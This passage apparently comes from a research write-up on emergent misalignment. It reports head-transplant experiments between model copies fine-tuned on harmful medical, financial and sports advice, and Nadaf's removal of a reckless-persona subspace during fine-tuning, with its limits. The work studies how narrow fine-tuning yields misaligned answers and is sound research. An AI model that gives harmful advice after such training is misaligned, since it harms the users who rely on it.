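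The transplants used only the three shared heads. The study measured how strongly each copy preferred fixed harmful answers to harmless ones, then replaced its shared heads' outputs with those from another copy:

recovery = (preference with donor's heads − preference with reverted heads) / (normal preference − preference with reverted heads)

Recovery compares the effect of the donor's heads with the effect of the recipient's own heads, so heads that do nothing in the recipient can't produce a high score. Average recovery ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial copy, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical copy. Recovery on single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73.

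Reverting the three shared heads changed the preference by 0.06 to 0.12, while fine-tuning had changed it by about 0.29 on a separate set of ten prompts. The heads may account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the change, so a recovery near 1 doesn't mean that they account for most of the misalignment. The study trained a copy on harmless medical advice but didn't use it as a donor, so some of the recovery could come from features of advice in general. It also didn't test which components read the direction.

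The copies also had the same original weights, training settings and random seed. The three heads may already have had similar roles before fine-tuning, which each round of training could easily have strengthened. The three copies are therefore not independent evidence that training tends to produce this mechanism, and other models may use different components. The finding that the copies rely on some of the same heads still holds, since two tasks in a single model share their weights too.

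Nadaf provides some evidence that fine-tuning builds on something already present in the model. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf computed a subspace from the difference between reckless and cautious personas. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but not necessarily the same variance. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the removal may have prevented it from learning to act as a bad adviser. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, which could mean the trained model can produce the same behaviour in other ways.
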